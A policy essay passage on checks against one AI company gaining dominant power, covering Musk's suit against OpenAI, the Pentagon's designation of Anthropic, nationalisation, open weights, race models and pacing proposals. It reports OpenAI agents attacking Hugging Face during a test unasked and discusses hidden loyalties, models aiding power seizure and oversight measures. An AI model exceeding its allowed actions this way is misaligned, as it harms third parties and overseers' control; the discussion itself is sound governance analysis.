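Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, claiming that they "stole a charity" to which he had given $38 million. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he asked the court to make OpenAI return more than $130 billion to its nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman, and undo the restructuring. A victory on those terms would have been the strongest restraint yet on a leading AI company.

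Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. On 18 May, after deliberating for about 90 minutes, nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The time limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, and the jury thought Musk knew by 2021 what OpenAI was doing. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it.

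The trial therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had kept its founding promises. Under the verdict form, jurors who found that a claim was filed too late were not to consider whether OpenAI had broken its trust, as Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains. Musk is right that nobody ruled on the merits, but he might well have lost on them too, because OpenAI's lawyers had evidence that he had wanted a for-profit company himself, as long as he controlled it.

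Musk said he would appeal, but months later the court hadn't entered the separate final judgment he needed to appeal immediately. The case has meanwhile moved on to whether OpenAI and Microsoft broke competition law. Musk and xAI object, for instance, that OpenAI discouraged its investors from funding rivals and that Microsoft had exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology. In June Rogers expressed doubts about these claims because of the "fierce competition" in AI, and in July she appointed a mediator.

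Her doubts point to a difficulty with using competition law against a future leader. A court has little reason to intervene while rivals are close. It would have a much stronger reason once one company had pulled away, but the first stage of this case took two years, and a lead in AI research might become decisive sooner than that.

### Anthropic's trust

If Anthropic were in the lead, the attorneys general would have much weaker grounds to intervene, because Anthropic was never a charity. Its equivalent of OpenAI's nonprofit is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company described in 2023. The trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic, choose a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority, and are supposed to weigh the public interest against the shareholders'.

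Anthropic's trust avoids OpenAI's main weakness, which is having the same people on both sides. But a large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent, and the trust has never had a public test like the one OpenAI's board failed in 2023. If a trust-appointed board dismissed a popular chief executive, it could face the same threat from staff that OpenAI's board did. Anthropic's share offering in November adds investors who may be less patient with directors who put the public interest first.

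### What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon

The federal government has already used its power as a customer against a leading AI company. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and on 26 February the company refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The department formally labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, and soon ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days. These dates come from the appeal court's opinion, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

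A supply chain designation lets the department exclude a supplier from its own systems and from its contractors' defence work. Hegseth issued designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that one designation was invalid and unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. In September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeal court in Washington, upheld the other by two votes to one.

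As the courts read them, one of the two laws requires a company to have a bad motive and the other doesn't. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeal court didn't dispute Lin's view that the law before her required a bad motive and that Anthropic had none. It held that the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, requires only that the secretary's fear be reasonable. The department had shown that Claude refused some questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would breach its terms.

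Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage" because Anthropic could enforce its restrictions through training (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery. The court thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court thus accepted a mild form of the concern about hidden loyalties, which is that whoever trains a model can influence how it behaves when someone else uses it. Unlike a hidden loyalty, however, Anthropic's restrictions were stated openly in its contract.

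Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant the law for sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that contractors must now agree to the secretary's demands or risk being called national security threats. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects a rehearing, because in three major cases since 2018 the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

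The designation has done little to restrain a company in the lead. Anthropic lost defence work, but it kept its terms, and by November its newest public model topped the Artificial Analysis index. The department could do without Claude because it could buy similar models elsewhere, which it couldn't do if one company were far ahead.

The dispute also sets an awkward precedent for anyone who wants the state to prevent concentrated power. The government punished the company for trying to limit what a government could do to its citizens. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, welcomed the ruling on the grounds that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command". He has a point, since voters didn't elect Anthropic, but the company's refusal was also one of the few obstacles to a lawful but dangerous order.

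### An inquiry and a voluntary accord

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. An official confirmed this to Reuters on 30 September, and Axios reported that the inquiry had begun weeks earlier. The FTC can compel companies to hand over internal documents, so it could learn about unreleased models. To stop a company, it would need to show that the company had broken a law, and getting far ahead through better research isn't illegal.

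On 29 September Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that they promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. An auditor who could examine internal models would fill a gap, since METR learned how fast Anthropic was accelerating only because Anthropic gave it access. But the accord is voluntary (Trump called it "morally binding"), so a signatory could abandon it just when it began to matter.

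Binding rules on the companies have come mainly from US states. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not limit how far ahead a company may get. The federal rule of 19 November on overseas data centres is also binding, but it restricts Chinese developers' access to chips, so if anything it helps the leading companies stay ahead.

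### Whether the government should own it

Brockman assumed in 2017 that OpenAI would eventually pass to the state. He gave Musk a three-stage plan in which the nonprofit would become a company in 2018 and later a "Government project (when: ??)".

The argument for public ownership is that if an institution is going to have this much power, voters should be able to change it. A government could also open the leader's best models to outside inspection, or share them with other developers, without waiting for a company to agree. Kim adds in *Why we need a TVA for AI* that AI companies have relied on publicly funded research, public infrastructure and tax incentives. His precedent is the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a public corporation that supplies electricity. In 1921, Henry Ford bid to take over the government's factories on the Tennessee River and lease the dam that powered them. Congress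 turned him down, and public control of the region's electricity expanded instead.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own half of every large AI company. Officials in the Trump administration have held preliminary talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about taking shares or a part of the profits. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer discusses both and argues against all such plans. He calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation and equity stakes or profit-sharing "soft". He objects to both because he thinks people discover which ideas work through competition, whereas a government that owned part of the industry would have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support. He would deal with the risks through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

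Thierer's argument is strong while the leading laboratories still compete. Half-ownership of all of them could create the problem it is meant to solve, because companies that now check one another would share a dominant shareholder. The argument is much weaker if one company already has a large lead, because nationalising it would replace a private monopoly with a public one, and there would be no competition left to protect.

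The more serious objection at that point is that nationalisation would move the power without dispersing it. In the United States it would go mainly to the executive branch, which already commands the armed forces and federal agencies such as the FBI. If the government had owned Claude in February 2026, there would have been no supplier to refuse Hegseth's terms and no lawsuit. Grogan already expects the government to develop a separate, classified line of AI that the public can't see or measure. Elections are a real check that no company faces, but they come years apart, and a president with exclusive use of the best AI might be tempted to interfere with the next one.

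Some proposals try to give the public a share without giving officials control. Kim mentions non-voting shares, which would pay citizens part of the profits but wouldn't restrain the company, and golden shares, which would let a government veto decisions that threaten public safety. A golden share could stop a company from building weapons without letting the government order it to build them, though its effectiveness would depend on who held the veto. Even a public corporation isn't necessarily independent. In 2025, Trump dismissed several directors of the Tennessee Valley Authority, leaving its board without a quorum. If a government took over one laboratory and left the others in private hands, there would at least be rivals able to examine that laboratory's models, provided the government didn't also use its power as a customer and regulator to weaken those rivals.

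## Whether easier copying makes the outcome safer

Several restraints on a leading company work only while rivals are close behind it. One way to keep rivals close is to make the leader's models easier to copy, by publishing weights, tolerating distillation or sharing training methods. People who worry about AI accidents and attacks usually consider copying a danger. But copying could also keep one company from dominating everyone else, and someone who feared domination enough might want even a dangerous model to spread.

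Easier copying lowers the chance that a single holder of advanced AI can dominate, because others then have comparable AI to defend themselves with or to offer customers. But it also gives dangerous capabilities to more people, some of them malicious and many of them careless, and leaves a cautious leader less time to make its systems safe before someone overtakes it.

### A calculation with invented numbers

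Suppose that a holder is anyone who controls a copy of a very capable AI and can remove its safeguards, and that each holder has a chance *q* of causing a catastrophe, by accident or on purpose. Suppose also that the chance of one holder dominating everyone else is 15% if there is only one holder, 5% if there are three and 3% if there are ten. These numbers are purely illustrative. With *n* holders, adding the two dangers gives a rough total:

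total risk ≈ chance of domination + 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

| Holders | Chance of domination | Total if *q* is 1% | Total if *q* is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 16% | 17% |
| 3 | 5% | 8.0% | 10.9% |
| 10 | 3% | 12.6% | 21.3% |

Ten holders are safer than one if *q* is below about 1.4% and more dangerous if it is higher. Nobody can estimate this kind of probability precisely enough to say whether it is above or below that threshold, so two people could agree about almost everything else and still disagree about whether copying is good.

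Three holders do better than one or ten at both values of *q*. This result depends on the invented figure of 5%, which implies that the first few rivals remove most of the danger of domination, roughly as Davidson expects. If he is right, the case for letting a second and third company catch up is much stronger than the case for letting everybody do so.

The table leaves out the effect of a shorter lead. If *q* is 1% for a lone holder with time to spare but 1.5% for each of ten holders racing one another, the total is 16% with one holder and 17% with ten, so ten holders are no longer safer.

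The calculation also treats the holders' catastrophes as independent. Ten copies of one model share its faults, so they may all fail or all work, which makes it less likely that at least one fails. Wider access could also lower *q* by helping defenders. But publishing a model's weights might create thousands of holders, whom nobody had chosen, rather than ten. Assuming independence, a thousand holders with a *q* of only 0.01% each would have about a 9.5% chance of causing at least one catastrophe.

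### Why racing teams take less care

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the best-known mathematical treatment of the lost lead. In their model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

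A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when it is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

If all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the best team is ahead of the second by Δ, the best team chooses

*s* = Δ/*e*

or full safety if that is more than 1. If it were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting corners and overtaking it. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the winner accepts a 70% chance of disaster. If the enmity is only 0.5, the chance falls to 40%.

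If the teams know nothing about capabilities, even their own, each chooses

*s* = *μ*/(*ne*)

again with a maximum of 1. Adding teams lowers *s* because each has a smaller chance of winning, and so gives up less by taking a risk. For teams with an enmity of 1 and a *μ* of 4, which means that skill can matter up to four times as much as skipping all precautions, the model gives these chances of disaster:

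| Teams | They know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 10 | 60% | 64% | 65% |

More teams generally make disaster more likely here, and so does more information. An extra team can reduce the risk if the teams barely mind losing and each knows only its own capability. Information raises the risk because a leader who knows that its lead is narrow has to cut back on safety to stay ahead, while one who doesn't know who is ahead can hope that its skill will be enough.

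Today's companies are closer to the last column than the first, since outsiders rank their models every week. If companies published the perplexity of their base models, as OpenAI has proposed, they would learn still more about one another. That would increase the danger in this model, where the teams can't agree to slow down. If they can agree, the same information might help them check that everyone complies.

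The model supports worries about a lost lead, but it can't settle whether copying is good because it leaves out the harm of one team dominating everyone else. In the model, a team that builds a safe AI and then rules the world has done as well as possible by its own standards. The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas in practice anyone who has downloaded a published language model might cause one.

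### EleutherAI's case for publishing weights

In 2021 EleutherAI explained that, despite taking safety very seriously, it wanted to publish a large language model, mainly to help research. People studying what happens inside a model need its weights, and some abilities appear only in large models, so researchers without much money couldn't otherwise study those abilities. GPT-3 already existed and hadn't caused a catastrophe, so the group was confident that models of that size were safe enough to study before more dangerous ones arrived.

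EleutherAI also argued that secrecy was futile. It thought that over 99% of the damage from GPT-3 had happened when OpenAI published the paper, because the paper showed that a simple method worked and well-funded groups could then build their own models. It expected the worst 1% of dangerous actors to do more than 99% of the harm, and thought they would get the technology whatever EleutherAI did. On this view, publishing would add many holders to the calculation above but hardly any dangerous ones. Finally, EleutherAI argued that propaganda and manipulation were problems before language models existed, and that people needed to study them and build defences instead of restricting one tool.

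These arguments were good for a model like GPT-3. They are weaker for today's frontier models, because the groups that can afford to build one are mostly companies, and a criminal who couldn't train such a model could run a published one. Even a temporary delay can be useful, because it gives defenders time to repair their software, as Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos did for some of them.

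EleutherAI said it would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters (over 5,000 times as many as GPT-3), because nobody could know what it might do. Of the founders, Leahy later started the safety company Conjecture and signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Leo Gao joined OpenAI to work on safety. Neither move contradicts the group's 2021 argument, which was about a model it thought harmless.

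The same disagreement divided the leading companies in the summer of 2026. OpenAI signed the industry letter asking US policymakers not to restrict open-weight models, and Anthropic refused. OpenAI gave up little by signing, since it keeps its best models closed. Anthropic's refusal fits both its warnings about misuse and its commercial interests. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* suggests that open models may be the greatest long-term threat to both companies.

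### Sharing the use of a model

API access lets people use a model without letting them remove its safeguards. Several proposals for limiting the leader's power rely on this.

Cotra considered the idea of keeping several companies at the same level. She objected that a close race leaves less time to make sure that AI systems do what people want, and that nobody knows how to keep companies level with any precision. She prefers to limit what the leader can do with its lead, so she wants to require companies to sell any model they use internally.

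Besides helping competitors with their research, this would let the government use AI as good as the company's own. Competitors still wouldn't equal the leader, which could run far more copies and could comply in name only by charging an enormous price or selling a version with most of its abilities switched off. If a model were too dangerous to sell, a strict rule would also stop the company from using it for research. That would slow the leader down, but it might also keep the model from people who would use it to improve security. Selling every model sooner would also give distillers more models to copy.

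Cotra would also require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and to have internal controls that stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly training them differently. She thinks a third party would have to check that companies follow both rules.

Training models to obey the law would make the most blatant uses of AI to seize power harder. But much of what a company might do to become dominant is legal, and the problem in Forethought's story about the AI engineers is a model that follows every legal instruction. Forethought therefore also recommends more specific limits. A model that does AI research should refuse to help anyone get around security or give another model a hidden loyalty. Several independent groups should test whether models keep to these limits, and auditors should examine the training data and code as well as the finished model.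 Security must keep even senior executives from using a version without safeguards.

Forethought also wants developers to share their models' capabilities with several independent groups, so that no small group has exclusive access. This is more selective than publishing the weights or selling to everyone. A legislature, a court, a rival developer and an outside inspector could all use the best model without criminals getting access to it. But someone would have to choose the groups, and if the company or the president chose them, the groups might not be very independent.

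Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. It also recommends more technical expertise in the legislature, not only in the executive branch, which matters if the president is one of the people who need watching. Buying from several suppliers helps only while the companies are close in capability, as they were when the Pentagon stopped using Claude.

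Davidson and his colleagues admit that a powerful leader might remove many of these safeguards on the way to taking power. They think that one side acting alone could not remove some of them, such as government oversight and contract terms built into the software, and that setting the rules early would make the others harder to abandon. Early on, nobody knows who will be ahead, so even people who hope to be powerful have a reason to want protection from everyone else.

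### Slowing the leaders down

Amodei has proposed a different approach, which he calls pacing. It would slow the leaders' progress instead of helping others catch up.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued on 12 September for slowing AI development because AI was speeding up AI research and recent accidents showed that companies didn't fully control their systems. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test, though nobody had asked them to. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He thinks an extra year or two now, spent on safety, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

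His plan had three steps:

- Outside evaluators work inside each company, with access like an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government support where the law requires it.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators at once and OpenAI soon followed.

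In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei moved from voluntary agreement towards legislation. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he proposed a law that would cover only frontier developers. They would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model when they start training it, when they start using it internally and when they release it. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release. Evaluators would work inside every frontier company. Regulators could also stop development of models above certain capability levels if safety hadn't improved to match.

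The proposal most relevant to one-company control is a waiting period. A model much more capable than its predecessors couldn't help build the next one for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own models. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic's CEO sees this as a first step that gives human researchers time to study a new model.

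If a company must wait before using each new model to develop the next, it can produce at most about six generations a year with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait, however fast its AI works. A 14-day wait would allow 26, so it would give people time to inspect each model but hardly limit the pace. A legal limit would matter most when research is fastest, which is also when a short lead becomes dangerous. If waiting periods stretched the doubling time from half a month to two months, a four-month lead would make the leader four times as capable as the follower instead of 256 times.

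A speed limit could reduce concentration without giving anybody a model they don't already have. But a company might get around it by making many small improvements, none of which counts as a large jump. Human researchers and older models can also keep working during any wait the limit imposes.

### What a voluntary delay does to the race

Anthropic has also put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, though smaller research projects continue. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and is moving over 100 more, Mynavi News reports. Anthropic is giving up part of its lead for safety, but that lead is small. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay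 would use up half of its lead.

If a careful company slows down alone, its competitors don't have to wait, and the slowdown may only let one of them take the lead. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to the same article.

Amodei answers that companies also compete to look responsible. He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies then take more interest in the practices. He acknowledges that Anthropic has more of this influence when it is in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that the added influence is worth the acceleration, because he thinks Anthropic's standards are still far too low and that it could influence others from second place.

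Delaying a model's training or its use in research slows the company itself, while delaying its release slows only everyone else. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk endorsed pacing but added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Musk's version would increase the advantage of whoever has the best internal model, and is almost the opposite of Cotra's proposal. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has suspended the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. If that is correct, Anthropic is using some of both kinds of delay.

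A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman published a statement suggesting flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, as UA.News reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A ceiling would do more than a speed limit to stop one company from pulling away, because the leader would have to stop at the ceiling while the others caught up. But several companies would then have AI at the highest level allowed. Whoever decides when to raise the limit would also have great power, and there is no agreed way to measure how much smarter than people an AI is.

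Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A ban that covered everyone would prevent one company from controlling a superintelligence, but if one government could secretly ignore it, that government might gain a monopoly.

### China and the problem of measuring speed

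Amodei wants to slow American companies while keeping them ahead of China's. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his measures for doing this, which include restrictions on chips, better protection against theft and action against distillation. These make copying harder. Without them, slowing the leading companies would help others catch up, so whether his plan would spread power or concentrate it depends on how well the measures work.

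The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* draws on a more recent race model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which a leader and a follower each decide whether to pause. In one case, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to take advantage. The follower stops sprinting if it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not if it just has fewer chips. Amodei's essay gives three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing evidence of accidents with China, so if the model is right, his priorities are reversed. The model is simple, though, and chip restrictions can still gain time if the follower's fears don't change.

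China's *Global Times* alleged that the plan used "regulatory monopolies" to hold China back, as Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Donald Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying that whoever wins AI wins.

Even willing governments would have trouble checking one another. The test ban treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them, but allowed them underground. The New Indian Express points out that a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where a model is answering questions about recipes. Checking compliance with a speed limit therefore requires people or instruments inside the companies.

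### Asking permission to coordinate

US law restricts agreements between competitors, including agreements to compete less. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or innovation under the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. Existing exemptions for joint research offer only partial protection. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) had warned in June that competition law might prevent even a verified pause.

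This has already affected less ambitious cooperation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks (2025)* describes concern inside the laboratories that working together on safety would attract regulators' attention. The International Center for Law & Economics gives two examples. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only public models, possibly because of competition law. When they and Google began sharing information about distillation in 2026, they weren't sure how much they could lawfully share.

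Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reports that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver to let competing laboratories discuss joint limits on the pace of development, and that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed variations on the idea within hours. Lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies have questioned whether the waiver would strengthen the largest companies, PYMNTS reports in *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

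AI companies have reason to ask for an antitrust exemption to coordinate their pace, because companies that meet to discuss how fast to go could also discuss prices or which newcomers to keep out. A joint limit on pace could also preserve the companies' current ranking, which benefits the leader. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse", though they also discuss how to structure safety talks until Washington takes the lead.

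Talks about how to test models for dangerous abilities need much less protection than an agreement to delay a model, and a narrow waiver could cover testing alone. The legislation Amodei proposed in November would also reduce the need for an exemption. If a statute sets the waiting period, a company that observes it is obeying the law and doesn't need an agreement with its rivals.

### Whether the rules would protect the leaders

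David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told the companies to stop pretending they needed competition law suspended "so you can form a cartel". He said that insisting on their own rules would prove they wanted regulatory capture, which means gaining control of the body that is supposed to regulate them. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes him and gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new major airline in 40 years.

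The economic part of this objection is that audits cost small companies about as much as large ones, and so burden them more. According to The American Conservative, Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year, to act as an evaluator. Anthropic can afford that, but most newcomers couldn't. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) adds that a rule a company already follows becomes an advantage once the state imposes it on competitors.

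Amodei's rules would exempt smaller developers, which answers much of this. A start-up with no frontier model would pay nothing, and one that could afford to train such a model could probably afford an audit, though perhaps not at Accenture's price. The rules would cause difficulty when a challenger was about to reach the frontier, where competition does most to prevent control by one company. A regulator that took a year to approve the challenger's first frontier model would protect the existing leaders for that year.

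Townhall also complained that the September essay ignored product liability, which would cost large companies more than audits would. The November essay addresses this. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei says that regulation shouldn't weaken existing liability and that obeying an AI law shouldn't excuse a company that failed to take reasonable care. He also thinks that federal law should set a minimum and let states go further. A company that only wanted to keep its market share would be unlikely to ask for these things, though a company can want both safety and an advantage.

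Critics have a stronger case about who does the inspecting. Sacks says METR isn't independent of Anthropic, and The American Conservative points out that METR got some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR has publicly criticized Anthropic's risk assessment, which suggests that these ties haven't made it lenient. But a new regulator shouldn't have to rely on one group's good character. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic itself has proposed that evaluators should have no financial ties to the developer and should be assigned by a system, so that companies can't pick the most lenient. Accenture's contract would not meet that standard.

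According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, objects that Amodei says a lot about making AI trustworthy but nothing about the officials who could switch it off. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes this objection hard to dismiss. Officials with the power to block a company's internal use of its model could stop that company from seizing control, but they might also use the power to punish a critic or force a company to accept military terms. Amodei wants use of this power to follow a clear procedure, which would help if courts could review each decision quickly.

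### Reducing concentration without spreading weights

Most of these proposals would limit one company's power without publishing its model. They need different things in order to work:

| Proposal | How it reduces concentration | What enforcement would need |
|---|---|---|
| Sell any model used internally | Rivals and governments get the same help as the leader | Inspectors who can see internal use, rules on price and quality, and a decision about models too dangerous to sell |
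| Train models to obey the law, not the company | An executive can't simply order them to help him seize power | Audits of training data and code, and security that executives can't bypass |
| Share use with several independent groups | Those who check the company have AI as good as its own | A fair way to choose the groups, and guaranteed computing time |
| Buy from several suppliers | No supplier can cut off or secretly control the whole government | At least two comparable suppliers, and systems that can switch between them |
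| Make new models wait before they help build others | A short lead grows more slowly | A test for large jumps in capability, evaluators inside companies, and penalties |
| Put a ceiling on capability | Followers can catch up with the leader | An accepted measure, limits on every country that could break it, and a way to decide when to raise it |

A government could start buying from several suppliers immediately, since that needs no new way to measure AI and no access to a company's secrets. It has to do so before one company is far ahead. The proposals to sell internal models and limit the speed of research would still be useful later, but they depend on outsiders knowing what a company is running on its own machines.

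That knowledge is still incomplete. Thezvi reports that evaluators haven't received quite the access the companies promised, because the companies also have intellectual property to protect. He expects that a company could meet the requirements for risk reports without saying anything useful. Amodei models the evaluators on bank supervisors, but Karpf (2026) argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties on a bank. An evaluator who found Anthropic or OpenAI breaking a promise could tell the public, but would need a regulator with legal powers to make the company stop.
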